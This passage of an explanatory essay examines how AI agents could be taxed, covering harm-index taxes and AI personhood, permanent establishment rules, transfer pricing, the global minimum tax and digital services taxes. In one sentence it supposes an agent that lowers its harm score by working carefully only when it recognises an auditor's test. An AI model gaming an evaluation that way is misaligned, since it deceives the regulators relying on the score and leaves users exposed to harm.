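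Avi-Yonah and colleagues adopt de Lima Carvalho's definition but change what counts as control. Under his version, OpenAI would control ChatGPT because it owns the product, profits from it and can switch it off. Avi-Yonah and colleagues instead call an AI autonomous if neither its programmers nor the corporation that owns it can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do, because it learns from experience. They say they made this change because they want to tax and regulate ChatGPT separately from OpenAI.

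This stretches the word "autonomous" a long way. A bank's trading software may be unpredictable too, but nobody thinks it is independent of the bank. The proposal also covers only "narrow" AI, which handles particular tasks, and classifies all existing AI as narrow. A 2026 model that can manage a shop, translate a contract and write software hardly fits that category, so a legislature would have to drop the limit to tax it.

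They reject the simpler option of raising the corporate tax on AI companies because Google and Microsoft earn money from many things besides AI, and because international agreements restrict the corporate tax in ways that might not apply to a new tax. In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah adds that big technology companies are very good at avoiding the corporate tax by shifting profits overseas and lobbying.

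Under the scheme, an owner would be liable for all the harm its AI did, even after taking every precaution, unless it put the AI into a shell company with no other assets. Avi-Yonah is sure that every AI company would choose the shell, because businesses did the same with asbestos. Each AI's income would then be separate from its owner's. For tax purposes, however, the AI itself would be the legal person, not the shell, so that a government could tax it differently from a company.

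The tax rate would depend on a harm index. The owner would score its own AI at first, and the Internal Revenue Service would audit the score. An index for a chatbot might include how often it invents facts or how much copyrighted work it uses. The index is modeled on the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that many investors use to choose companies. Regulators could revise the indices as AI changed, which Avi-Yonah considers an advantage over the fixed risk categories of the European Union's AI Act.

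The revenue would go to the countries where the AI's users live. The AI's programmers, servers and corporate owner may be in three different countries, and the owner can easily move the servers, whereas users mostly stay where they are. Users are also the people the proposal is meant to protect. The tax would not depend on the treaty rules about physical presence, which the next section covers.

### Two harm scores

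The proposal doesn't include a scale or any rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the harm index runs from 0 to 100 and the tax rate, in percent, is half the score. The translation agent sometimes makes up sentences, and one of them might put the wrong dose in a medicine leaflet. The table compares a careless version of the agent with a careful one, assuming both make the same profit.

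| | Harm score of 60 | Harm score of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rate | 30% | 10% |
| Tax on a $600,000 profit | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Left for the owner | $420,000 | $540,000 |

Taking more care usually costs money. If the owner could get from 60 to 20 by paying $50,000 a year for a second model to check every translation, the profit would fall to $550,000 and the tax to $55,000, leaving the owner with $495,000 instead of $420,000. The checking would pay for itself as long as it cost less than about $133,000 a year. If customers were spread evenly over ten countries, each country would collect $5,500 instead of $18,000.

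So the tax can work as intended, but only on an AI that makes a profit. An agent that broke even would owe nothing, whatever its score, and most of the documented agent businesses of 2026 lost money. An owner could also arrange for its AI to break even. The shell company might pay its parent $600,000 a year to license the translation software, which would move the whole profit out of the AI's accounts. Multinationals already do this with patents and trademarks. Tax authorities respond by asking what an unrelated business would have paid, but there may be no similar deal to compare for a one-off AI.

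The scheme is also a poor way to replace lost revenue. Avi-Yonah acknowledges that "the ideal regulatory tax raises zero revenue", because the harm it taxes has stopped. If the harm tax replaced the 21 percent corporate tax, any AI with a score below 42 would pay a lower rate than an ordinary company does now. If the shell company owed both taxes, the state would keep its corporate tax revenue, but it could collect that revenue without making the AI a person.

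### Does the AI need to be a person?

According to Avi-Yonah and colleagues, Christina Dimitropoulou, a tax scholar at Maastricht University, argues that making AI a person only for tax purposes would create more administrative work than the separate accounts would justify. She also argues that it would achieve little internationally, because the AI would fall under the same rules that make its income hard to tax now. In her book *Robot Taxation* (2024), she concludes that robots are capital and that the pressure for a robot tax should lead to a broader reform of business taxes.

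Avi-Yonah and colleagues reply that personhood should not be judged on tax alone, because it could also help with lawsuits and intellectual property. They add that a legislature could extend existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones for each field. That argument was stronger before four American states passed laws denying AI personhood. On international taxation, they respond that she assumes the country of residence would collect the tax, whereas they would give that right to users' countries. This avoids her objection, but a country can tax sales to its own residents without declaring the seller's software a person, and several countries already tax large digital companies in a similar way.

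Dulevski and Ilieva (2025) point out in *Future Taxation of Robots* that direct taxes in the EU normally require a person or entity with legal personality. They also ask how anyone would calculate the income of a robot that has no salary. This is difficult for a welding robot in a car factory, but the translation agent's income is what customers pay minus its computing costs. Dulevski and Ilieva also found it hard to imagine a robot issuing invoices, but the agent in Bottleneck Labs' experiment billed strangers without trouble, although it had difficulty doing the work.

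In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a way to deal with harm caused by an AI without making the AI a person. They compare an AI to an employee or other agent whose principal is responsible for what it does. Because an AI has no intentions, they argue, courts should ask whether the people who designed, trained or used it took reasonable care, or in some cases hold them liable even if they did. They also argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. If a chatbot accused someone of crimes that never happened, they would have courts treat the chatbot as a defective product and hold its designers liable if they had been negligent.

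Avi-Yonah and colleagues agree that any rule has to change what humans do, but they think lawsuits are too slow and expensive. Most newspapers can't afford to sue OpenAI over copyright the way The New York Times can. The case over Google's book scanning took a decade, and by the time Google won in 2015, its search engine was dominant. People defamed by a chatbot have even less money than newspapers, and it is hard for them to sue as a group because each case is different.

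This is a good argument for a tax over lawsuits, but not for personhood. Governments tax cigarettes because they are harmful, and the manufacturer pays. A legislature could tax OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT in the same way, at a rate that rose with ChatGPT's harm score. Because this would be a new tax on a product, most of the usual complaints about the corporate tax would not apply. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly argues, about AI law generally, that attributing an AI's conduct to people serves the practical purposes of personhood without its moral complications.

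Part of the appeal of taxing machines may be psychological. *Why Tax Robots* opens with its authors meeting Boris, a humanlike robot that answered questions about Spanish tax law at a conference in Barcelona. The paper attributes growing support for robot taxes more to unconscious and institutional biases than to sound principles of taxation. An AI agent with a name and a shop is probably even easier to imagine as a taxpayer.

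### Measuring the harm

Any version of the tax, with or without personhood, needs a defensible score. Invented facts can be counted, but the result depends on the questions asked. A model that rarely errs on simple geography questions may do much worse on obscure court cases. The amount of copyrighted text in the training data is easier to count, but the courts haven't settled how much of that use is illegal. Avi-Yonah and colleagues accept this uncertainty and want a statistical measure of harm instead of a legal finding. Owners would therefore pay more tax for conduct that a court might later call lawful.

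Someone would also have to combine different kinds of harm into one number. Avi-Yonah mentions an AI-written foraging guide that could lead readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, and there is no obvious way to weigh a poisoning against a thousand false rumors. ESG ratings have a similar problem, as different agencies often rate the same company very differently. Unlike an investor, who can ignore a rating that seems wrong, a taxpayer with $120,000 at stake would challenge it in court.

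It is also unclear who is responsible for the score. If the translation agent runs on another company's model and invents a sentence, the fault may lie with the model's developer or with the deployer who skipped the checking. This problem is easy to miss with ChatGPT because OpenAI both develops and sells it.

Avi-Yonah told Michigan Law that he worries most about who would set the scores. If the tax authority set them, it would in effect set tax rates without Congress, so he prefers an outside body.

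In the same interview he suggests giving an AI its own bank account and telling it to maximize the balance by all lawful means. The AI would then avoid harm to pay less tax. In his 2024 lecture he had said instead that an AI would not respond to incentives and that the tax would influence people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The newer idea suits the agents of 2026 better than the chatbots he had in mind in 2024. But an agent with that instruction would gain just as much from lowering its score without reducing the harm, for example by translating carefully only when it recognized an auditor's test.

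### What a shell company protects

The shell companies could leave victims worse off. Suppose the translation agent's mistakes injured several patients and a court awarded them $5 million. A shell with $300,000 in the bank could pay only $300,000, and the parent company would normally owe nothing. Owners can already use shells this way, but the scheme would push all of them to do it.

The authors answer that owners depend on the income from their AI and would still want to reduce the harm it causes. This is convincing for ChatGPT, which OpenAI could hardly abandon. It is less convincing for a cheap agent whose owner could close one shell company after a bad year and put a copy of the agent into another, with a clean record and no debts.

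Tax debts could go unpaid in the same way. If the shell paid its profit to the owner every month, it might have nothing left when the $180,000 bill arrived. American law lets the tax authority pursue people who emptied an insolvent company, but the authority has to find them first, and they may be abroad.

In mid-2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that such an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. The post introduces an essay on a possible remedy, requiring agents to hold a certain amount of capital if nobody can trace them to a responsible human or institution. The essay is about making AI behave well, but the same rule could protect tax revenue. A government might make every AI company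 deposit a year's expected tax before it could open a bank account or take card payments.

The harm tax would do little about an ownerless agent, because there is no owner to set up a shell or fear a lawsuit. De Lima Carvalho's proposal would at least give the tax authority a debtor, but that helps only if the authority can get at the money. The US government can already claim property in court without treating it as a person. In November 2020 it brought a case against about 69,370 bitcoins from Silk Road, an online drug market, with the coins themselves as the defendant. But the hacker who held the coins had agreed to give them up. With an ownerless agent, there might be no person who could agree to that or who knew the key to the wallet.

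## Which country may tax an agent's profit

Even when it is clear who owes the tax, countries have to settle which of them may collect it. Suppose the deployer of the translation agent lives in London and owns it through a company registered in Bermuda. The agent runs on rented computers in Finland, and its customers live in ten countries, including Canada. All these countries have some connection with the $600,000 profit. Under present rules Finland and Canada would probably collect no tax on it, and Britain's claim would depend on whether someone in Britain makes the company's decisions. If nobody there does, that may leave only Bermuda, which taxes the profits of large multinational groups but not those of small companies.

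### Where a company is resident

A country can normally tax all the profit of a company that is resident there, wherever its customers are. The United States decides residence by incorporation, so a Delaware company is American whether people or software run it. Many other countries also look at where a company is managed.

Britain's rule goes back to a 1906 case about De Beers. The company was registered in South Africa and mined diamonds there, but its directors made the most important decisions in London, so the House of Lords held that it was resident in Britain. Many tax treaties use a similar test, the place of effective management, when two countries both claim a company as resident. This is where the key decisions about the business as a whole are really made. In 2017 the OECD dropped the test from its model treaty and left the two tax authorities to settle each case between themselves,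 but many older treaties still contain it.

If the deployer sets the prices and chooses the markets from her flat in London, the Bermuda company is very probably resident in Britain and owes 25 percent of its profit, or $150,000. If the agent makes those decisions, the company's residence is much less clear. A court could look for the person who can overrule the agent or switch it off, who is the deployer in London. That seems the most sensible approach, but British judges have usually asked who actually controls a company rather than who could. A court could also look at where the computers are, though a cloud provider can move software to another country overnight. Or it could decide that the company has no place of management outside Bermuda.

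The deployer could avoid the uncertainty by hiring a director in Bermuda. In *Wood v Holden* (2006), the Court of Appeal accepted that a Dutch company was resident in the Netherlands because its director there had made the decision, even though the director had signed documents prepared by outside advisers. A Bermuda director who read the agent's plans and approved them might protect the company in the same way for a modest fee, but one who signed without reading them would be a greater risk.

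An ownerless agent has no registration and no managers, so neither test gives it a tax residence. De Lima Carvalho's fictional country, which collects no tax, was a response to this problem.

### Shops, vending machines and servers

A country can also tax some of the profit of a company resident elsewhere. Tax treaties limit this right, and most of them follow the OECD's model treaty. Under the model, Canada, for example, may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment in Canada, meaning a certain minimum presence there. This holds however much the company sells to Canadians. Tax havens often have no such treaty with the customer's country. That country can then apply its own law to a company resident in the haven, but many countries' laws set a similar test.

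Under Article 5 of the model, a permanent establishment is first of all a fixed place of business. The OECD's *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment*, which courts and tax authorities use to interpret treaties, requires premises or equipment at a distinct place with some degree of permanence. A regular market pitch can be enough. Countries have not normally counted a place that a business kept for less than six months.

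If an agent runs a shop, it is therefore easy to tell which country may tax the profit. Sweden can tax the profits of a café in Stockholm, whoever manages it. A vending machine may also be a permanent establishment if the foreign company that set it up goes on operating and maintaining it for its own account, but not if the company leases it to someone else.

The Commentary treats an online business's website and server differently. A website consists of software and data, so it has no location and cannot be a place of business. A server is equipment in a particular building, so it can be a place of business, but only for a company that has it at its disposal. A company that pays someone else to host its website normally does not have the server at its disposal, even if it chose the server. The same reasoning would apply to the translation agent, which rents computing from a cloud company.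 Finland could tax the cloud company's profit on the $400,000 computing bill but not the profit from the translations.

The result might change if the Bermuda company leased a server in Finland and ran it itself. The server could be a permanent establishment even without staff there, because the OECD treats it like an oil company's automatic pumps, which can be one with nobody present. It would depend on what the server does. Displaying advertisements would not be enough, but taking orders, processing payments and delivering the product automatically could be, and an agent that sells and delivers translations does all three.

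Britain does not accept this. According to HMRC's *INTM264700*, a page in the British tax authority's manual, a server cannot by itself be a permanent establishment of a business that sells through a website, even if the business owns the server. Tortorella (2026), in *Can a Line of Code Be a Taxpayer?*, complains that tax authorities around the world interpret the rules differently and leave taxpayers without clear guidance. The server rule is a good example, although a company can avoid Finland's interpretation by renting computing instead of owning a server.

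Finland would gain little even from a broader rule, because the OECD's approach assigns profit to a permanent establishment largely according to the important work that people do there, and nobody works at the server.

### Contracts made by software

A company with no fixed place of business can still have a permanent establishment if a representative makes contracts for it. Lawyers call this person a dependent agent, a term that predates AI agents. The original rule covered representatives with authority to conclude contracts in the company's name. Companies could avoid it by having a local salesperson negotiate everything and someone abroad sign, so the OECD widened the rule in 2017.

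According to HMRC's *INTM264510*, the newer version also covers a person who "habitually plays the principal role leading to the conclusion of contracts" that the company routinely approves without material changes. Britain adopted this wording in its own law for accounting periods beginning on or after January 1, 2026. Older treaties with the narrower wording remain in force.

The translation agent finds customers, agrees a price and accepts the job, which is what the rule describes. But the rule applies to "a person" acting in the country, and in the model treaty a person is an individual, a company or another body of persons. The OECD considered a version of this problem in 2003 and concluded that a website cannot be a dependent agent because it is not a person. An AI agent can negotiate in ways a 2003 website could not, but it isn't a legal person either.

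The cloud company is a person, but it normally doesn't count as the translation company's dependent agent. It has no authority to make contracts for its customers, and it serves many of them in the ordinary course of its own business.

If the translation company employed a saleswoman in Toronto who negotiated its contracts with Canadian clients, it would probably have a permanent establishment in Canada. Canada could then tax the part of the profit that her work produced. If the company replaced her with an AI agent running in Finland, Canada would lose that claim and the tax on her salary, even if the clients and translations stayed the same.

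The model's optional rule for services would not help Canada. The OECD offers it to countries that want to tax foreign service companies with no fixed place of business there. The rule usually applies only if an individual is in the country performing the services for more than 183 days in a twelve-month period. An agent could translate for Canadians every day of the year without meeting that condition. OECD members also agreed that a country should not tax the profit on services performed abroad just because the customer lives in the country.

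### The debate over Article 5 in 2026

In May 2026 the tax writer Lucas Gribinski argued in Tax Notes International that Article 5 fails for autonomous AI. The article was the first of three. In the second he argued that existing reforms fall short, and in the third he proposed an "autonomous AI nexus", where nexus means the link that entitles a country to tax. De Lima Carvalho examined agentic AI as a permanent establishment in the same issue as Gribinski's first article.

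The words of Article 5 support part of Gribinski's conclusion. In *Rethinking the Nexus Rules in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Business Models*, Nyamongo gives the usual reason, which is that a permanent establishment depends on a fixed location and human activity, and autonomous AI breaks the link with human activity. This is true of the dependent-agent rule but less true of the fixed-place rule, which has covered unattended machines for decades. An AI agent falls outside the fixed-place rule mainly because its deployer rents computing power instead of running a server.

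Countries could try to fix the dependent-agent rule by agreeing to treat an AI agent as a person under that rule only. This would be a much smaller change than taxing the AI itself, because the deployer would remain the taxpayer. But the rule also requires the agent to act in the country that wants to tax the profit. An agent running on a computer in Finland arguably makes its contracts in Finland, even when the customer is in Toronto. The change would then help Finland tax the profit, rather than Canada, and the company could move the agent to a country with no corporate tax.

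To help Canada, the rule would have to treat an agent as acting wherever its customer is. That would amount to taxing by user location, as Avi-Yonah and colleagues propose. Kenya's 2025 draft rules also do this, using a Kenyan internet or billing address to identify local users, according to EY's *PE Watch* (2025). A country could openly adopt such a tax for all online sellers, without having to decide which programs are autonomous. If the rule covered only autonomous agents, a company could avoid the tax by having a person in Bermuda approve each sale with a click.

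The OECD has not yet made any such change. In November 2025 it approved the first update to its model treaty in eight years (OECD, 2025), and the main changes to the guidance on Article 5 concerned people who work from home and companies that extract natural resources. A translator working from home in Toronto might therefore give a foreign employer a permanent establishment, but an AI agent would not, even if it did the work of a hundred translators.

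Negotiations at the OECD and the United Nations could still change the rules. Countries in the OECD's wider tax group have asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy (Law360, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). At the United Nations, governments are negotiating a tax convention with a separate protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the convention as an attempt to give developing countries more say over how multinationals pay tax. Those countries have the most to gain because they have many users of AI and few companies that sell it.

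### How a group divides its profit

A permanent establishment matters most when a single company does business in several countries. But a multinational usually owns a separate company in each country, and these companies trade with each other. Since they have the same owner, they could set prices that put all the profit where tax is lowest. Transfer pricing rules require them to charge each other what unrelated businesses would charge.

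When no comparable sale exists, as with a one-off AI, tax authorities look at who performs the important functions and who controls the risks. Under the OECD's guidelines, a company controls a risk if it is able to decide whether to take it on and how to respond to it, and actually makes those decisions. A company that only supplies money gets only a return on that money.

Suppose the translation business belongs to a British parent company with a subsidiary in Bermuda. The subsidiary paid $500,000 to build the agent. Two managers in London set the prices and decide which jobs, such as medicine leaflets, are too risky. The group makes a profit of $600,000 after paying them. At the 8 percent return from the earlier example, Bermuda may tax $40,000 of that profit and Britain may tax the other $560,000. At a rate of 25 percent, the British tax is $140,000.

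The managers then leave, and the agent sets the prices and turns down the risky jobs. The subsidiary owns the agent, pays for its computing and signs the contracts. The subsidiary can argue that it performs every function and controls every risk through its own software, so all $600,000 belongs in Bermuda. Britain would collect nothing unless someone in London still did important work.

Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) explain in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* why the present rules do not settle this. The rules never expressly require a natural person to make the important decisions, but their structure assumes that every decision belongs to someone a tax authority can identify and locate. The Bermuda subsidiary could rely on the lack of an express requirement, and the British tax authority could rely on the assumption.

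HMRC would have a good reply if people in London still set the agent's goals and spending limit and could overrule it. Those are decisions about risk, and an unrelated company would have to pay the people who made them. The reply becomes weaker as the instructions become more general. If the only instruction were "Make money from translation", it would be hard to justify assigning $560,000 a year to the person who typed it.

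The group would also have to explain how the agent came to be in Bermuda. When a British company transfers valuable software to a subsidiary, it must charge a market price, and the gain is taxable in Britain, so moving a business that already earns $600,000 a year is expensive. It is much cheaper to put a new agent in Bermuda before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

Britain's second defense is its controlled foreign company rules, which tax a British parent on some of its foreign subsidiaries' profits. Those rules depend largely on whether people in Britain perform the significant functions behind the profit, so replacing those people with an agent weakens both defenses.

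### How much profit already moves

Multinationals were shifting profits on a large scale long before AI agents. Miller's *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Minimum Tax* puts the annual cost of tax havens to governments at hundreds of billions of dollars, a figure that includes their use by wealthy individuals. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that multinationals shifted about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022. That was about 35 percent of the profit they booked outside their home countries, and the lost tax came to nearly a tenth of the world's corporate tax revenue.

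These estimates are uncertain because researchers have to infer what the profit in each country would have been without tax avoidance. Some economists think the underlying data count part of the profit twice. The figures for 2022 also predate the global minimum tax. But even a much lower estimate would mean that companies with many employees report profits outside the countries where those employees work, and a company without employees has fewer ties to any country to begin with.

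*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy (2026)* models a country that buys its AI from abroad. In the simulation, robots replace routine workers and AI replaces more highly skilled ones. The country can tax the robots' income because they are physically there, and a 15 percent tax raises about 1.5 percent of output. The robot tax does not apply to the AI's rent, about 13 percent of output, which goes abroad untaxed every period. The 13 percent depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The contrast is still useful because a translation agent, unlike a welding robot, can serve a Canadian factory from another country.

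### The 15 percent minimum

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, to make profit shifting less rewarding. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15 percent tax on its profit in a country, it owes a top-up tax that brings the rate to 15 percent. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, published in September 2026, reports that the EU, Britain and numerous other jurisdictions have started to apply it.

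Three rules determine who collects the top-up. The low-tax country has the first claim if it has adopted a domestic top-up tax. If it hasn't, the country of the group's parent company can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If the parent's country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

Before calculating the top-up, the group subtracts a percentage of its payroll and of the value of its tangible assets in the low-tax country. *Substance-Based Income Exclusion* explains that the rules treat staff and physical property as good evidence of real economic activity. For 2026 the deduction is 9.4 percent of payroll and 7.4 percent of tangible assets, and both rates fall in stages to 5 percent in 2033.

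The table compares two groups that each make a profit of €1 billion in a country with no corporate tax. Both have €200 million of buildings and equipment there. One has a payroll of €300 million there, and the other uses agents and has no staff.

| 2026, € million | With a payroll | Without a payroll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Deduction for payroll | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| Deduction for tangible assets | 14.8 | 14.8 |
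| Profit subject to the top-up | 957.0 | 985.2 |
| Top-up tax at 15% | 143.6 | 147.8 |

The group without staff pays about €4.2 million more. At the 2033 rates the difference would be only €2.25 million. So the minimum tax slightly favors employers, but nobody would keep a €300 million payroll to save €4.2 million. A group run by agents could also regain the deduction by buying computers. If it put €2 billion of its own servers in the country, its top-up would fall by about €22 million. The software itself earns no deduction because it is not tangible.

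More importantly, both groups pay nearly 15 percent. If a large group uses agents to justify moving profit from Britain to Bermuda, it now saves about 10 percentage points of tax instead of 25. But Britain still loses its 25 percent tax on that profit, and a top-up paid in Bermuda doesn't replace it.

Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda, which have low taxes, expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Speck asks whether this means the tax is working or will start a new round of competition, with havens attracting companies through regulation and incentives. Ireland, which had a 12.5 percent rate, expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

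### The exception for American groups

Many of the companies most likely to earn large profits from AI agents are American, and since January 2026 they have been treated separately. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies. In June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the two rules that let other countries tax profits earned elsewhere. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official justification is that the United States already taxes its companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

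The 147 members of the OECD's wider tax group approved this "side-by-side" arrangement on January 5, 2026. It covers fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, and only the United States qualified when it was approved, according to RSM, an accounting network. Whether a group benefits depends on where its ultimate parent is located, so a French group doesn't escape the two rules by owning a subsidiary in America, as *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains.

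American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries that have them, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*. If the table's group without staff had an American parent, it would still owe €147.8 million to a zero-tax country that had adopted such a tax. If the country had not, no other country could collect the top-up. The United States would tax the profit under its own rules at about 12.6 percent, or €126 million, and possibly less if the group paid high taxes elsewhere.

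The arrangement lowers the tax somewhat for a profitable American AI company but does not abolish it. It also moves tax revenue between governments. Australia expected to lose $174 million from the package, according to a headline in Tax Notes International. Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for corporate tax transparency, told the International Bar Association that the package both weakens and preserves the minimum tax.

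The package also lets countries offer certain tax incentives without triggering a top-up tax, up to a limit that depends on payroll or tangible assets. Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* notes that companies with few employees and little physical property will benefit less. A company consisting of an agent and a cloud account would get almost no benefit.

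### Agents below every threshold

The translation agent's sales of $1,000,000 would have to grow several hundredfold to reach the minimum tax's €750 million threshold. Every agent business known to have made money so far is even smaller. The minimum tax was designed for groups the size of Microsoft, and it does not stop small companies from using a zero-tax country.

Even a large company could stay outside the OECD's model rules, which apply only to multinational groups. To count as one, a group must have at least one company or permanent establishment outside the parent's country. A single company in a zero-tax country could sell an agent's services worldwide without subsidiaries or branches. Renting computers in Finland and selling to Canadians doesn't create a permanent establishment, so the company would not be a multinational group even with €1 billion in sales. A human business of that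 size could hardly operate without foreign offices, but one run by agents might.

Splitting a business into small companies doesn't avoid the rules as long as one owner controls them all. If a parent company owned 1,000 agent companies in several countries, each with sales of €1 million, the rules would treat them as one group with sales of €1 billion. But companies count as a group only if ownership or control connects them. A thousand companies with no members, of the kind Bayern described, might have no parent to connect them, and the same is true of a thousand agents with no owner.

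Agents are therefore most likely to avoid every country's tax on profits if they sell online, rent their computing, have no human sales staff and belong to a small company in a country without a corporate tax. The deployer may still owe tax at home. Britain can tax a resident on income that she has arranged for a foreign company to receive, even if the company never pays her anything. The London deployer could therefore owe tax on the whole $600,000, but HMRC would first have to learn that the Bermuda company was hers.

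## Digital services taxes and other taxes levied by the customer's country

Canada cannot tax the translation agent's profit if the agent has no permanent establishment there, but it can tax what Canadians pay for the translations. More than a dozen countries already tax the revenue of large digital companies in this way, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). Most of these taxes wouldn't apply to the translation agent, because it is far too small and sells a service they don't cover. But governments that want to tax AI sold from abroad will probably use them as a starting point.

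### From profit to revenue

In the 2010s, Google and Facebook sold advertising across Europe and reported much of the profit in low-tax countries such as Ireland. Tax treaties kept the customers' countries from taxing that profit. But the treaties generally cover only taxes on income, and several governments reasoned that a tax on revenue fell outside them. In 2018 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide tax of this kind, at 3 percent. EU tax laws need the consent of every member, and a few small countries refused. France introduced its own tax in 2019, and Britain followed in April 2020.

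A digital services tax (DST) taxes a large digital company's revenue from users in the taxing country, whatever its profit. The usual justification is that users create part of the value, since nobody would visit a social network without posts. A 2018 UK government paper gave this as the reason for choosing to tax search engines, social media and online marketplaces.

The argument suits some AI products better than others. A chatbot company that trains its models on users' conversations gets data from them as well as money. The translation agent gets a document and a payment, much like a human translator.

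### Britain's 2 percent tax

According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the British tax takes 2 percent of the revenue that the three kinds of service earn from British users. A group pays only if these services bring in more than £500 million a year worldwide, including more than £25 million from British users. The think tank TaxWatch explains that the first £25 million from British users is exempt. A marketplace that earned £600 million in fees, £125 million of it from British users, would therefore pay 2 percent of £100 million, or £2 million, regardless of the value of the goods sold on it.

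| Financial year | Revenue from the UK tax (£ million) |
| --- | --- |
| 2021–22 | 380 |
| 2022–23 | 576 |
| 2023–24 | 678 |
| 2024–25 | 808 |

The UK government had expected its digital services tax to raise only £275 million in 2021–22. A headline in Tax Notes International (2026) gives the latest annual figure as $1.3 billion. Even so, £808 million in revenue is only about 0.1 percent of what HMRC collects.

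Britain's digital services tax is hard to avoid. A company can't reduce it by paying a Bermuda subsidiary for a license, because costs aren't deductible. Moving staff or servers doesn't reduce it either if the users stay in Britain. HMRC has found no avoidance or fraud since the tax began, only mistakes and disagreements about the rules.

That is good evidence, but it comes from a small number of very large companies with audited accounts and reputations to protect. HMRC has not had to use its plans for companies that refuse to pay and have no British presence. Collecting the tax from an agent selling from Bermuda would be harder.

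### Losses and higher prices

A tax on revenue does not depend on costs. A 2 percent tax on the translation agent's $1,000,000 of sales would raise $20,000, or 3.3 percent of the $600,000 profit. If computing costs rose from $400,000 to $990,000, the tax would still be $20,000, but the profit before the tax would be only $10,000. The tax would also add to the losses of an agent that was already losing money.

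Britain's digital services tax partly accounts for profitability. A service with an operating margin below 2.5 percent can choose to pay 0.8 times that margin, as a share of its taxable revenue, instead of the full 2 percent. With a margin of 1 percent, it would pay 0.8 percent of its taxable revenue, and with a loss it would pay nothing. This is fairer than charging every service the full 2 percent, but easier to manipulate, because the tax again depends on which costs count, and a company could inflate payments to its own subsidiaries to look unprofitable.

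Customers may also end up paying the tax. Google added a 2 percent surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent. The British tax doesn't apply to goods that a retailer sells directly to consumers on its own site, so a small shop selling through Amazon can bear a cost that Amazon's own retail business doesn't. The government reported in its review that use of all three taxed services has grown since 2019, but cautioned that this is not conclusive evidence about the tax's effects.

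For an AI agent, who bears the tax would depend on competition. As long as the translation agent earns large rents, its owner could absorb the $20,000 tax. If rivals forced its prices down near its costs, it would have to charge more or shut down.

### Would an AI business pay it?

The translation agent is exempt from the British tax because its sales are less than 1/500 of the worldwide threshold. Even if it were as big as Amazon, it would probably be exempt, because British law defines an online marketplace as a service that lets its users sell things to other users, and the agent is the only seller on its service. If it found human translators for its customers and took a commission, it would be running a marketplace, and the commission would count.

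It is less clear whether the tax applies to large AI companies. HMRC's *Digital Services Tax Manual* lists the same three services, and AI isn't among them. A developer that sells other businesses access to its model looks most like a cloud company, and TaxWatch notes that the tax excludes cloud data services. But a chatbot might count as a search engine. The law largely gives "internet search engine" its ordinary meaning and mainly excludes search boxes that cover a single website. A chatbot acts as a search engine when it searches the web and returns links, but not when it writes a poem or fixes a spreadsheet.

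A lot of money could depend on the answer. Suppose a chatbot company earned £2 billion a year from British subscribers. If the whole product counted as a search engine, the company would owe 2 percent of the revenue above £25 million, or £39.5 million. If HMRC accepted that only a quarter of the revenue came from search, the company would owe £9.5 million, and if none did, it would owe nothing.

Whether the company owes tax could also depend on how it makes money. The tax the EU is considering would cover online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of user data, so a chatbot company would pay it if it sold advertisements but not if it made its money from subscriptions.

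AI agents might reduce the revenue from existing DSTs. A person looking for a kettle may click on an advertisement and then buy through a marketplace, so both the advertising platform and the marketplace earn taxable revenue. An agent could skip the advertisement and order directly from the manufacturer. The platforms may well find ways to charge agents, but it would be risky for a government to expect DST revenue to keep doubling every few years.

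### The international alternative

Britain always meant its digital services tax to be temporary. Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 agreement that produced the global minimum tax, was supposed to replace such taxes. Its main part, Amount A, would have applied to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent. Customers' countries could have taxed a quarter of the profit above that margin, even if the group had no permanent establishment there.

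An AI company with revenue of €50 billion and a profit of €15 billion would have €10 billion of profit above the 10 percent margin, and a quarter of that is €2.5 billion. If a tenth of the company's sales were in Britain, Britain could tax €250 million of profit, which at 25 percent would raise €62.5 million. A 2 percent tax on the same sales would raise about €100 million.

Amount A would have raised less from this company and would never have applied to the translation agent. But it covered nearly every industry, so nobody would have had to decide whether a chatbot counted as a search engine. It would also have taken nothing from a company without a profit, which makes it fairer than a DST but less useful for taxing an AI company that spends all its revenue on computing.

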